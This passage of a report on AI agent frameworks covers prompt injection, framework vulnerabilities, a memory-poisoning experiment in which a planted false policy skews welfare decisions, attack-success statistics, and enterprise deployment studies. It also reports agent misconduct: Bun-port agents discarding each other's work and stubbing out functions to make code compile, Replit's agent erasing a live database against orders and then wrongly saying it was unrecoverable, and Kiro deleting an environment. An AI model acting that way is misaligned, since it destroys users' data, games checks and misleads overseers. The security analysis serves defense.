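Both the model and the framework can miss silent errors. Suppose 800 customers paid twice, but the order database returns only the first 500 and reports success. The reply is valid and the list is plausible, so neither the framework nor the model detects a problem. The agent refunds 500 people and reports that it has finished. Retries and checkpoints don't help, because no step has visibly failed. To catch the error, the shop would need a second source, such as the payment provider's count of duplicate charges, and a rule that stops the refunds if the two numbers differ.

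## Security audits, attack tests and tests for privacy leaks

The recovery experiments injected faults at random or copied common ones. An attacker instead searches for an input that makes an agent do damage, so a weakness that would almost never cause harm by accident can still make a framework unsafe.

### Why agents are harder to secure than chatbots

If someone tricks a chatbot, a person still has to act on its bad answer, but an agent can act by itself. The online shop's bug-fixing agent reads messages from strangers, has access to source code and perhaps payment keys, and writes explanations that other people read. Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and external communication the "lethal trifecta". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, cites it and a similar rule from Meta that an agent should have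 at most two such powers unless a person supervises it. A bug-fixing agent can hardly work without all three, so the shop can only limit each one.

Conventional software can keep commands apart from data, so a database can store a customer's message without executing any of it. But a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the customer's message only as data.

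Whether a planted instruction does harm depends on both the model and the software around it. Suppose n planted instructions arrive each month, the model follows each with probability m, and the framework and its tools let the resulting action through with probability h. The expected number of successful attacks per month is n × m × h. Model developers can lower m through training, while frameworks mainly lower h by limiting what an agent can reach. For example, an agent without access to payment keys can't leak them. With ten planted instructions a month and m = 3%, an agent that holds the keys would leak them about once every three months if nothing stopped it (h = 1).

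Some attacks don't involve the model's judgment, because they exploit a hole in the framework's own code.

### Holes in framework code

Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, has had several such vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a function that let people run public workflows without logging in. The function accepted new code from the caller and ran it without a sandbox, so a stranger could take control of the server. Version 1.9.0 fixed this. On March 25, 2026, five days after the entry appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

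The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports two further critical flaws that affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The only fix is version 1.13.0, released in October. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalog at the end of that month, but six other Langflow flaws were. Until version 1.13, Langflow's default settings also logged users in automatically with full privileges, although this behavior was marked in the code as intended only for development. An engineer who installed Langflow on a public server without changing those settings would have left it open.

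Other flaws involve the way frameworks save and reload data. LangChain marks the objects it saves with an internal label. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, it didn't neutralize that label in user data, so it could treat a user's text as one of its own objects when reloading it. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, warns that an attacker could extract secrets this way and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. NVD's own assessment works out to 8.2 because it assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable software. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, so early 1.x releases had it too.

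LangGraph had a related problem in its checkpoints. Check Point Research, part of a security company, found three flaws in how LangGraph handled them, and an attacker could combine two of these to run code on the server. LangGraph has over 50 million downloads a month, but the flaws affected far fewer teams. A team was at risk if it hosted LangGraph itself, stored checkpoints in SQLite or Redis, and let users control how the application searched old checkpoints. LangChain has patched all three flaws, and its managed cloud service uses a different database.

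Two flaws in Semantic Kernel show how a framework can make prompt injection much more damaging. Microsoft (2026) found that a default search filter inserted text chosen by the model into a line of code and then ran it. The developers had blocked a list of dangerous terms, but the list was incomplete. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package instead permits only a short list of safe operations. The .NET version mistakenly let the model call a function that copied files out of a sandbox, with no limit on where it could write them. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* gives 1.71.0 as the fixed version and suggests checking file paths as a temporary measure.

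Microsoft argues that the model worked as designed in both cases and that the fault lay in software that used its output unchecked. The fix did belong in that software, but both attacks also required the model to follow a malicious prompt, so a more resistant model would have made them harder.

Attackers can also tamper with a framework that has no flaw of its own. On November 17, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that the added code collected passwords and cloud credentials every time Python started, even in programs that never used the framework. The Python Package Index has since quarantined both releases. It is unclear how the attackers got permission to publish.

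A team that installed only pinned versions would have avoided the malicious releases, but it also needs a quick way to approve patches for vulnerabilities like Langflow's.

These cases show that widely used frameworks have contained serious vulnerabilities, mostly of kinds that web developers have known about for decades. They are not enough to tell which frameworks are more secure, because researchers examine popular ones most closely, and a framework with no recorded flaws may never have been audited.

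### An audit of default protections

A framework can be free of such holes and still leave an agent unprotected. In *The Containment Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used documentation, source code and earlier security studies to check LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK against six principles. They counted a framework as natively compliant with a principle if the protection was on by default. "Optional" in the table means that a developer has to configure the protection, and often that it covers only part of the principle.

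| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each planned action against a policy before executing it | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limit each session's tools, arguments, call rate and duration | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Validate every write to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Check data wherever it passes from one stage to the next | Optional | Absent | Optional |
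| Require verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitor runs and intervene when something looks abnormal | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the 18 ratings is a native pass. Two people rated each case independently and agreed well (κ = 0.81).

It does depend on a strict standard. Agents that run inside one program on one server have little need to sign their messages cryptographically, so a missing signature isn't always a weakness. The memory rating for OpenAI's kit is also questionable. Hossain and colleagues mark memory as absent because the kit has no memory layer of its own, but the experiments on memory tested its built-in conversation history. They cite documentation from 2024, which they consulted in 2025, so newer versions may do better.

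The finding about defaults is still useful to a company, and it is consistent with the feature comparison by Derouiche and colleagues. Teams with little security experience will probably have the weakest setups.

### One false entry in a benefits agent

Hossain and colleagues then tested the possible effects of a missing memory check. They built a LangChain agent that decided on invented welfare claims from five regions. It had to approve a claim if the income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two people. Each run had 40 claims. At the eleventh, they added a note to the agent's memory with a false policy of denying applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000.

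With Qwen-2.5 3B, a very small model, accuracy across three runs fell from 90.8% to 55.8%, and wrongful denials in Region B rose to 88.9%. After the note, the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant the note targeted. Only about eight of 40 claims would come from any one region, so the 88.9% is based on only a few applicants per run.

Larger models were no safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o made no mistakes before the attack, but each got 5 of 40 claims wrong after it, probably just the ones the note targeted. The small model got 14 wrong with the same random seed, so the stronger models seem to have followed the false policy more precisely. They had no way to recognize it as false because it was stored in the memory where real policies would be.

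A second test used five eligibility conditions and 80 claims. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5% (probably from two to seven of eight applicants), while overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from zero to 75% and accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The conference abstract of *The Containment Gap* calls the corruption "invisible to standard monitoring", which is too strong for a drop of that size. But an agency rarely knows the right answer to every claim, so it would more likely monitor the overall approval rate, where a few extra denials in one region could easily go unnoticed.

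The simulation shows that if a false entry gets into this agent's memory, LangChain doesn't stop it from changing later decisions. It doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed in practice, because the researchers wrote the entry themselves. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) offers some evidence that attackers could plant such entries. It cites an attack called MINJA that did so through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store. The simulation paper's projection of about 8,900 wrongful denials a month at a large agency is still speculative, because it applies the small model's rate to an imagined caseload and assumes that nobody corrects the error.

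Hossain and colleagues also added two guards. One checked each memory entry's source, format and wording against fixed patterns and rejected the false note every time. The other allowed only listed tools and folders. It stopped all 100 forbidden actions, including 50 attempts to read files outside the permitted folder, all of which had succeeded without it. The guards added 0.016 and 0.129 milliseconds per call.

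These perfect scores are less impressive because the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the patterns. They acknowledge that differently worded notes could get past the memory check. The folder limit is more robust because it depends on which file an agent requests, not on how the attacker phrased the request. The paper also proves that memory checks and policy checks together prevent lasting harm from a single poisoned entry, assuming that the memory check rejects every hostile entry, which is difficult to achieve.

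### How often current models follow planted instructions

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. For coding, Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. According to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of attempts that came through outside content, such as a web page or a customer's message.

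No successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. For coding, it is unclear whether the 0.41% success rate is per scenario or per attempt, and attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. If it is per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would succeed in 56% of scenarios.

OpenAI's figure has a similar problem. At a 2.87% failure rate, an attacker making 24 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. VentureBeat cites a test in which attempts to get GPT-5.2 to break its safety rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns. That model is older and the attack is different, but the result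 shows that a single-attempt rate can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

Readers can't use the published numbers to rank the developers either. VentureBeat's comparison found that only one developer had published how attack success grows with repeated attempts, or how results change with its safeguards turned off. Developers also test models in their own software, often with extra protection, so a team that runs the same model in its own LangGraph agent may see a higher attack success rate.

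Attacks still succeed in more realistic tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and uses a program to check whether an attacker managed to steal data or manipulate a system. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to look for failures, but even one confirmed theft shows that a model isn't immune. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

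A framework should therefore assume that m is small but not zero. Even a very low rate can produce an incident at a company that handles 300 bug reports a day, and the company can't fix the model by itself.

### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The bug-fixing agent needs to read the payment code but not the live payment keys, since tests can use fake ones. If an attacker plants an instruction to copy the live keys, the agent has no access to them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* extends this idea by treating the agent as an untrusted tenant on the company's servers. The servers enforce every limit, so the limits hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The company grants the agent more freedom for one class of actions at a time.

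Least privilege takes little computing time, judging by the 0.129 milliseconds for Hossain and colleagues' tool guard. The larger drawback is that it prevents the agent from doing some of its work. If the double charge comes from a shared library in another repository, an agent with access to only one repository will have to stop and ask. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate actions their guard blocked. Somebody also has to maintain every list of permitted tools.

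A sandbox limits the damage from code that the agent writes and runs. This protection fails if anything connects the sandbox to the host without checks, as the file-copying function in Semantic Kernel did. A sandbox with open internet access also can't stop an agent from sending source code out. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that a sandbox intervenes while a script is running, so it can stop the script halfway and leave files or records in an inconsistent state. *LACUNA* instead has a compiler check the agent's whole action before any of it runs. This prevents half-finished actions, but developers have to describe in advance what each action may touch.

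Separating instructions from untrusted data addresses prompt injection more directly. The simplest method is to label outside text as data and train the model to obey it less. This reduces attacks but can make an agent less useful. This may have happened in Xu and Wu's experiment, where agents mostly followed outdated instruction files over the code.

A stricter method uses two models. One reads the customer's message but has no tools, and can return only fixed fields such as an order number and a type of fault. The other plans the repair and receives these fields but not the message. An instruction to copy the payment keys fits none of the fields, so it doesn't reach the planning model. But a decisive detail, such as "it only happens when I switch from Wi-Fi to mobile data", may not fit any field either, and would then be lost too. The code and test output that the planning model reads could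 also contain planted instructions, for example in a library that someone else wrote.

Memory defenses involve similar trade-offs. The defense in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* keeps new entries in an untrusted area and moves them to trusted memory only in a fixed, structured form that carries little authority. This may make memory less expressive, according to the paper itself. For the shop, such a form can hold "refund fix rejected in March" but may not have room for the reasons.

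The last defense is human approval, which suits actions that the company can't undo. Frequent requests take up a lot of engineers' time. If each of the 300 daily reports led to four requests and an engineer spent a minute on each, the approvals would take 20 hours a day. Asking only about the final change would take five hours. Engineers who approve hundreds of routine requests may also stop reading them closely. Each request should show the exact action and its target, because an attacker who has influenced the agent can also influence how the agent describes the action.

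How much these defenses reduce an agent's usefulness is not well established. In the benefits test, the memory guard did no visible harm: with it on, accuracy returned to 96.7% for the small model and 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. But the test included no genuine policy changes that looked like attacks. A real agency would have some, and if a guard silently dropped them, the agent would keep following old rules. A company can measure both the protection and the lost usefulness by running its own past tasks with and without a defense, then counting blocked attacks, blocked legitimate actions and finished repairs.

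### Where source code and personal data go

An agent can spread private data without any attack. Suppose the customer who paid twice includes a phone number and a home address in the bug report. The framework puts the report and the shop's payment code in the prompt and sends it to the model provider. With accumulation memory, it resends both at every call, so a 50-turn repair transmits the address 50 times. How long the provider keeps each request depends on its contract with the shop.

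The framework also writes the address to the trace. If the shop uses an outside service to store traces, another company gets a copy. LangChain can remove phone numbers before text reaches the model, but that doesn't protect the trace if the framework has already recorded the message. Checkpoints also contain the run's state, so the flaws that Check Point Research found in LangGraph's storage concern privacy as much as control of the server.

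Shared memory can expose the customer's address to agents that don't need it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In AutoGen's group chats, all agents share one conversation history. In LangChain, agents that use the same memory store under the same name can receive each other's content, and tool results enter the history with little filtering. The paper focuses mainly on poisoning, but private data can spread the same way. An agent that writes public release notes could receive the address because a repair agent looked it up.

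Finally, the agent's output may include the data. The agent may copy the customer's order into a new test as a realistic example or quote the complaint in its explanation of the change. Once an engineer accepts the change, the address is in the repository's history, and everyone who copies the repository gets it.

### Tests for leaks

Existing tests mostly measure deliberate theft. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the unguarded agent disclosed files outside its folder in all 50 attempts, with each of three models. This uniform result suggests the test measured what the tools permitted rather than how easily an attacker could persuade the model. Microsoft found a similar fault in Semantic Kernel, where a function for uploading files to the sandbox accepted any file on the host, including credentials. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract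 a company's data without the user doing anything.

Much less is known about accidental leaks, such as one customer's address appearing in another customer's reply. An agent that resists most attacks may still leak data this way, because no attacker is involved and the agent may include the information as a helpful detail.

A company can test for privacy leaks with marked data. It invents a customer with a unique name and address, places a unique comment in the source code, and runs the agent on ordinary tasks. It searches every outgoing request, trace, memory entry and output for the markers. It should also look for paraphrases, since a summary may turn an address into "a customer near the harbor". If 300 runs produce no leak, the true rate is probably below 1%. At 300 reports a day, that could still mean nearly three leaks a day, so the company would need a much larger test before relying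 on the result.

### Why deletion is hard

If the customer asks the shop to erase the address, the shop has to delete the original message and any copies in stored chunks, summaries, extracted facts, checkpoints, traces and backups. The provider may also have its own copies.

Searching for the address will find exact copies but miss reworded ones. A framework could solve much of this by recording the sources of each summary or fact. When the shop deletes the message, the framework would then delete or rebuild everything that depends on it. To remove one conversation from a summary of ten, the framework has to summarize the other nine again, and it can only do so if it still has them.

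Tests of selective forgetting don't measure any of this. A proper deletion test would plant a marked record, let the agent summarize and reuse it, request deletion, then check both the storage and the agent's answers.

Deletion can also conflict with security. After fixing Semantic Kernel, Microsoft advised companies to look for signs of an attack during the entire time they ran a vulnerable version. A company that had deleted its logs after a week could not do that. One compromise is to keep records of an agent's actions longer than the text it read, although file names and tool arguments can also contain personal data.

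### Local models and retention limits

Some companies forbid employees to send source code to outside providers. A local model, which runs on the company's own machines, avoids this transfer. A retention limit instead lets the provider process the data but requires it to delete its copy early or store none. These remedies affect different copies:

| Location of the data | Local model | Retention limit at the provider | Retention limit in the company's own systems |
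|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No copy | Copy disappears sooner | No effect |
| Traces, checkpoints and agent memory | No effect | No effect | Copies disappear sooner |
| Accepted code and sent messages | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

A local model gives the strongest protection against leaks at the provider, but it requires suitable hardware and staff. Running the model locally doesn't make the agent harder to attack. The small Qwen model in the benefits test ran locally, and the false policy note corrupted it as completely as it did the commercial models. If a local agent can send email or open web pages, a planted instruction can still make it send the code elsewhere.

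A retention limit is cheaper and lets the company keep using the strongest models, including those that best resist prompt injection. But the company has to trust the provider to comply, and the limit can't recover anything that leaked before the deadline. Short limits on the company's own traces and memory help with either choice, though some data should be kept longer. The company can probably delete the address of the customer who paid twice once the refund arrives, but the agent will need the reason for the March decision for as long as the shop uses that code.

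## Surveys, interviews and case reports from companies

Many companies now give AI agents access to source code and customer data, even though attack tests show what could go wrong. Few companies publish how their internal agents work, so researchers mostly have to ask them what they run and what precautions they take.

### How deployed agents work

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The survey figures below come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so most questions have far fewer than 86 answers. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a random sample with the same number of answers, although this sample was not random.

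| Practice among deployed agents | Share | Answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | ±12 points |
| Fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 | ±13 points |
| A delay of minutes or longer is acceptable | 66% | 53 | ±13 points |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 | ±15 points |
| Another model judges the output | 52% | 31 | ±18 points |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 | ±17 points |

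The shop's agent needs roughly ten steps for the double-charge repair if all goes well: one search, three file reads, two edits, two test runs and a proposal. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, OpenHands averaged 69 steps per repair. Most of the surveyed agents therefore work in much shorter stretches than the coding agents in benchmark experiments.

Teams used human checks for 74% of the agents. The abstract's wording, that these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", goes further than the data, because respondents could choose several methods and the figure doesn't show how many depend on human checks most. In 39% of cases, a team combined human checks with a model that judges the output. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other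 five built their own benchmarks, mostly from old test cases, logs and support tickets.

Long delays are acceptable for most of these agents because they replace slow human work in the background. One prepares requests for insurance approval, and another helps engineers sort incidents. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could let their agents run without a user waiting. The five exceptions included voice agents, for which delay was the hardest problem. For the other teams, the small delays that most frameworks add to each call would hardly matter.

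The interviews and the survey gave opposite results on framework use. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own agent loop with direct calls to a model, while 61% of the surveyed systems used a framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph (25%). Pan and colleagues conclude that teams building production agents prefer custom code, but they found their first interview teams at large technology companies with AI research groups and recruited survey respondents through channels such as an agent conference, an online course and social media. A simpler explanation is that only companies with many skilled engineers write their own loop.

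Teams that avoided frameworks said that they needed to connect the agent closely to their own infrastructure, that they found the basic loop easy to write, or that company policy prohibited certain outside libraries. They did not cite lost memories or failed recoveries. The interviews therefore support the maturity claim only in part. They show that many frameworks don't fit into a large company's systems, which is a different fault from the ones reviewers usually name.

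### Reliability from restrictions

When Pan and colleagues asked developers for their top challenge, 38% chose "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category combines reliability, robustness and scalability, so the survey results can't be used to rank the three. The interviews are clearer, but they raise the question of how these systems reached production if agents are unreliable.

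The answer that Pan and colleagues give is that teams make the system reliable without making the model much more reliable. Fourteen of the 20 used models as sold, with no further training, and 16 fixed the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the sequence. Other teams limit what an error can reach:

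- An agent that investigates incidents can read production systems and write a bug report, but it can't change anything.
- Agents that do write code work in a sandbox, and rule-based checks run before their changes go further.
- Some agents can act only through a simplified interface that hides the production system, or have only the permissions of the employee using them.
- Companies often release an agent to their own staff first, because staff can spot errors and the errors cost less.

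Short runs help for a similar reason. If each step has a 1% chance of error, about 10% of ten-step runs contain an error, compared with about half of 70-step runs. In the longer runs, the engineer also has to search many more steps for the cause.

Interviewed teams also said they relied on restrictions such as read-only access instead of separate security measures. They said they put correctness before security, although 69% of surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Newer models don't always make a system more reliable. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade broke workflows the team had tuned to the old model's behavior.

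This is good evidence of why teams restrict their agents but weak evidence of how much the restrictions help, because every team in the sample had reached at least a pilot. Teams that imposed the same limits and still failed would not appear in it. The ten-step figure may also be out of date. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and some may have allowed longer runs since then as models improved.

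### Six levels of adoption

A smaller set of interviews looks only at software engineering. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, spoke to 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a six-level scale:

- Level 0, individual use: employees use AI tools on their own initiative.
- Level 1, assistants: the company provides tools that help with code, debugging and documentation.
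- Level 2, task agents: agents own a limited task, such as reviewing a proposed change or analyzing logs.
- Level 3, collaborative AI: people direct several agents that delegate work to each other across phases of development.
- Level 4, system builders: agents produce complete software from a high-level description.
- Level 5, self-optimizing AI: agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves.

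This scale describes what a company has made part of its normal work, while the scale by Tang and colleagues describes what an agent can do. Seven companies were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. A company's level is based on the most advanced practice its participants reported, so most of its teams may be at a lower level.

The agents at Level 2 companies all produced output that someone or something could check before anyone used it. At one company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. At Level 1, two participants said that for complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging what the tool had generated.

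### The gap between ability and verification

Four of the 12 companies had experimental agents that could do more than the company would use in its regular work. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this a "capability–deployment verification gap" and trace it to two causes.

They call one cause information asymmetry: the agent lacks knowledge that the company's own engineers have. The knowledge may be scattered across documents and departments, may be more than a model can use at once, or may involve in-house languages and hardware that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Confidentiality rules make this worse when they keep documents away from the strongest models. One Level 1 company used agents to find scattered product information but wouldn't let AI tools write the code embedded in its products, because that code was hard to review and debug. A participant there said it was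 unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information." The shop's agent also lacks information it needs if nobody has told it about the March decision.

The other cause is that agents haven't been qualified. In safety engineering, qualifying a tool means establishing, with documented evidence, where it works and how it fails. One Level 2 company in a safety-regulated industry built a group of agents for risk assessment. The agents broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated the severity of each and produced a table of safety requirements. A person judged only the final result, to avoid biasing the agents along the way. The company still couldn't use the system for safety work, because its rules required documented limits on a tool's behavior, and nobody could supply them for a system whose output varies between runs.

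This company needed both better information and better checks. Its tests and code analysis caught some faults in generated code, but they couldn't establish that the code met the intent of a regulation. Better checks would still need the full requirements to judge the code against. People therefore remain the last check, and one safety-regulated company requires two people for each code review. Human review becomes the bottleneck as agents produce more code.

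The study's sample is small and probably overstates adoption, because the researchers recruited, through professional networks, people who already knew about AI. Member companies of Software Center, a research partnership, paid for part of the study. Still, the explanation fits the reviews of published studies, which found industrial agents concentrated in testing, where a program can check the result.

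### Two rewrites with the old program as a guide

None of the 12 companies reported Level 4. One project in May 2026 came close, though its agents worked from an existing program instead of a high-level description. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had a long list of crashes and memory leaks that Rust's compiler would have prevented. Over the following months, GitHub moved the runtime of its Copilot agent, which manages sessions, tools and model calls, to Rust.

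| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Model cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Harness | Claude Code, running about 50 scripted workflows | GitHub's own Copilot |
| Method | Everything at once | One component per pull request |
| Tests | Existing suite with over a million checks | Automated tests, with regular releases throughout |
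| Supervision | One engineer, plus two reviewing agents per change | One lead engineer, plus teammates who reviewed the work |

Bun's test suite made the project possible because it was in TypeScript and could test the Rust version without changes. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

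During the port, up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but freed memory that another library was still using.

About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began running Git commands that hid or discarded each other's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner fixed both problems by changing the agents' instructions, and told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Some tests used up the machine's network connections, wrote gigabytes to disk or started about 10,000 processes. Sumner decided that instructions alone were not enough to contain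 these tests, so he had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Such projects depend heavily on prompt caching to limit their cost. The agents read 72 billion cached tokens and 5.9 billion uncached ones, and wrote 690 million. At Claude Fable 5's input price of $10 per million tokens, with cached tokens at a tenth of that, the input would cost $131,000. That leaves $34,000 of the bill for output, or about $49 per million tokens. Without caching, the same work would have cost about $813,000 instead of $165,000.

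The port passed every test, but by July users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the code that added a file to the list Bun watches for changes was inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the file was added only in debug builds. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

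Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes both the model and the harness. Willison independently confirmed part of his account, that Anthropic ships the new version to its users, by finding the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. Nobody can check the estimate that three engineers would have needed a year, but large rewrites do have a poor record. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month plan can stretch past two years because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

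GitHub avoided that problem differently, by replacing one component at a time in the live code and shipping 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, an average of about 6,000 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read all of the new code, and Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that nobody read all of it.

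In its publicity, GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". The engineer, Stephen Toub, describes the work in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Jovanović points out that colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. The $120,000 covers only tokens, and Engineer's Codex adds roughly three weeks of Toub's time. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when run as a separate process and 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside another program. Users still had to turn on the second mode in October.

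A rewrite suits agents unusually well because the old program defines the correct behavior. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behavior, as several of Bun's regressions show. Both teams used a harness from their own parent company or product line. Both cases are strong evidence that agents can do large, checkable jobs, but they don't test the general frameworks that the maturity claim is about.

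### Ordinary maintenance and new products

Microsoft's .NET team reported on ten months of agent-written pull requests in the code that runs .NET programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers, the team merged 535 of 878 pull requests and had a success rate of 67.9%. But 535 is only 61% of 878. The higher rate would fit a total of about 788, so it probably leaves out some 90 requests that were still open.

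The agent's success rate ranged from 54.5% for performance work to 84.7% for cleanup and removal. It did well at narrow, mechanical changes and badly at architectural judgment. After the team wrote proper setup instructions, success rose from 41.7% to about 71%. That gain is much larger than the 2.4 points Gloaguen and colleagues measured for instruction files, but the agent itself may have improved between the earlier and later months being compared. The team searched for reverted changes by title and may have missed a few. It didn't measure computing costs or most effects on quality.

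Reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck, as it had at the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed. Another Microsoft team has gone much further in handing over review. In *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), engineer Bas Brekelmans describes how the team took the product from an empty repository to worldwide release in about four and a half months. On October 21, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about 135 each. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than four minutes per request.

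Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change. Engineers didn't try to read them all, and concentrated on risky changes and those on which the reviewing agents disagreed. Agents could propose changes but couldn't decide what was allowed. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the checks catch faults. In the agent projects that Xiong and colleagues examined, tests caught only about a third of the inserted faults.

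Reviewing agents may also miss the same faults as the writing agent if both run on the same model. Sumner had separate agents write and review Bun's code because he believes an agent that has written code is biased toward getting it accepted. Two of these reviewers checked every line but still missed the 19 regressions.

### Two accidents in production

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online programming platform. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It erased the live database anyway, which held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

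Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The freeze on changes had existed only as text in the prompt. Sumner's ban on certain Git commands was also only text, and it appears to have worked, but his agents could have destroyed only a copy of the code, while Lemkin's agent had access to the data itself.

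The other accident involved Amazon's cloud service. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed user error, saying an engineer had set permissions too broadly and any developer tool could have caused the same interruption. It added that the problem affected one cost-reporting service in one region in China, and that it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

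Both explanations can be true, since an agent chose a destructive action and the permissions allowed it. But a company that sells coding agents has an interest in blaming the permissions, and outsiders can't settle the question without the trace. After both accidents, the companies responded with limits on access and extra review, much like the restrictions Pan and colleagues found in working deployments.

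### Who answers and who publishes

A survey can overstate how often agents succeed if successful companies are more likely to answer it. Suppose 100 companies try agents and 40 succeed. If half of the successful companies respond but only a tenth of the others do, the survey gets 20 successes and 6 failures, an apparent success rate of 77%. Pan and colleagues don't estimate a success rate, but selection affects their other results. For example, 83% of respondents who had compared an agent with an alternative preferred the agent. The figure covers only agents that had reached a pilot or production, and few teams would be likely to take an agent that far if they preferred the alternative.

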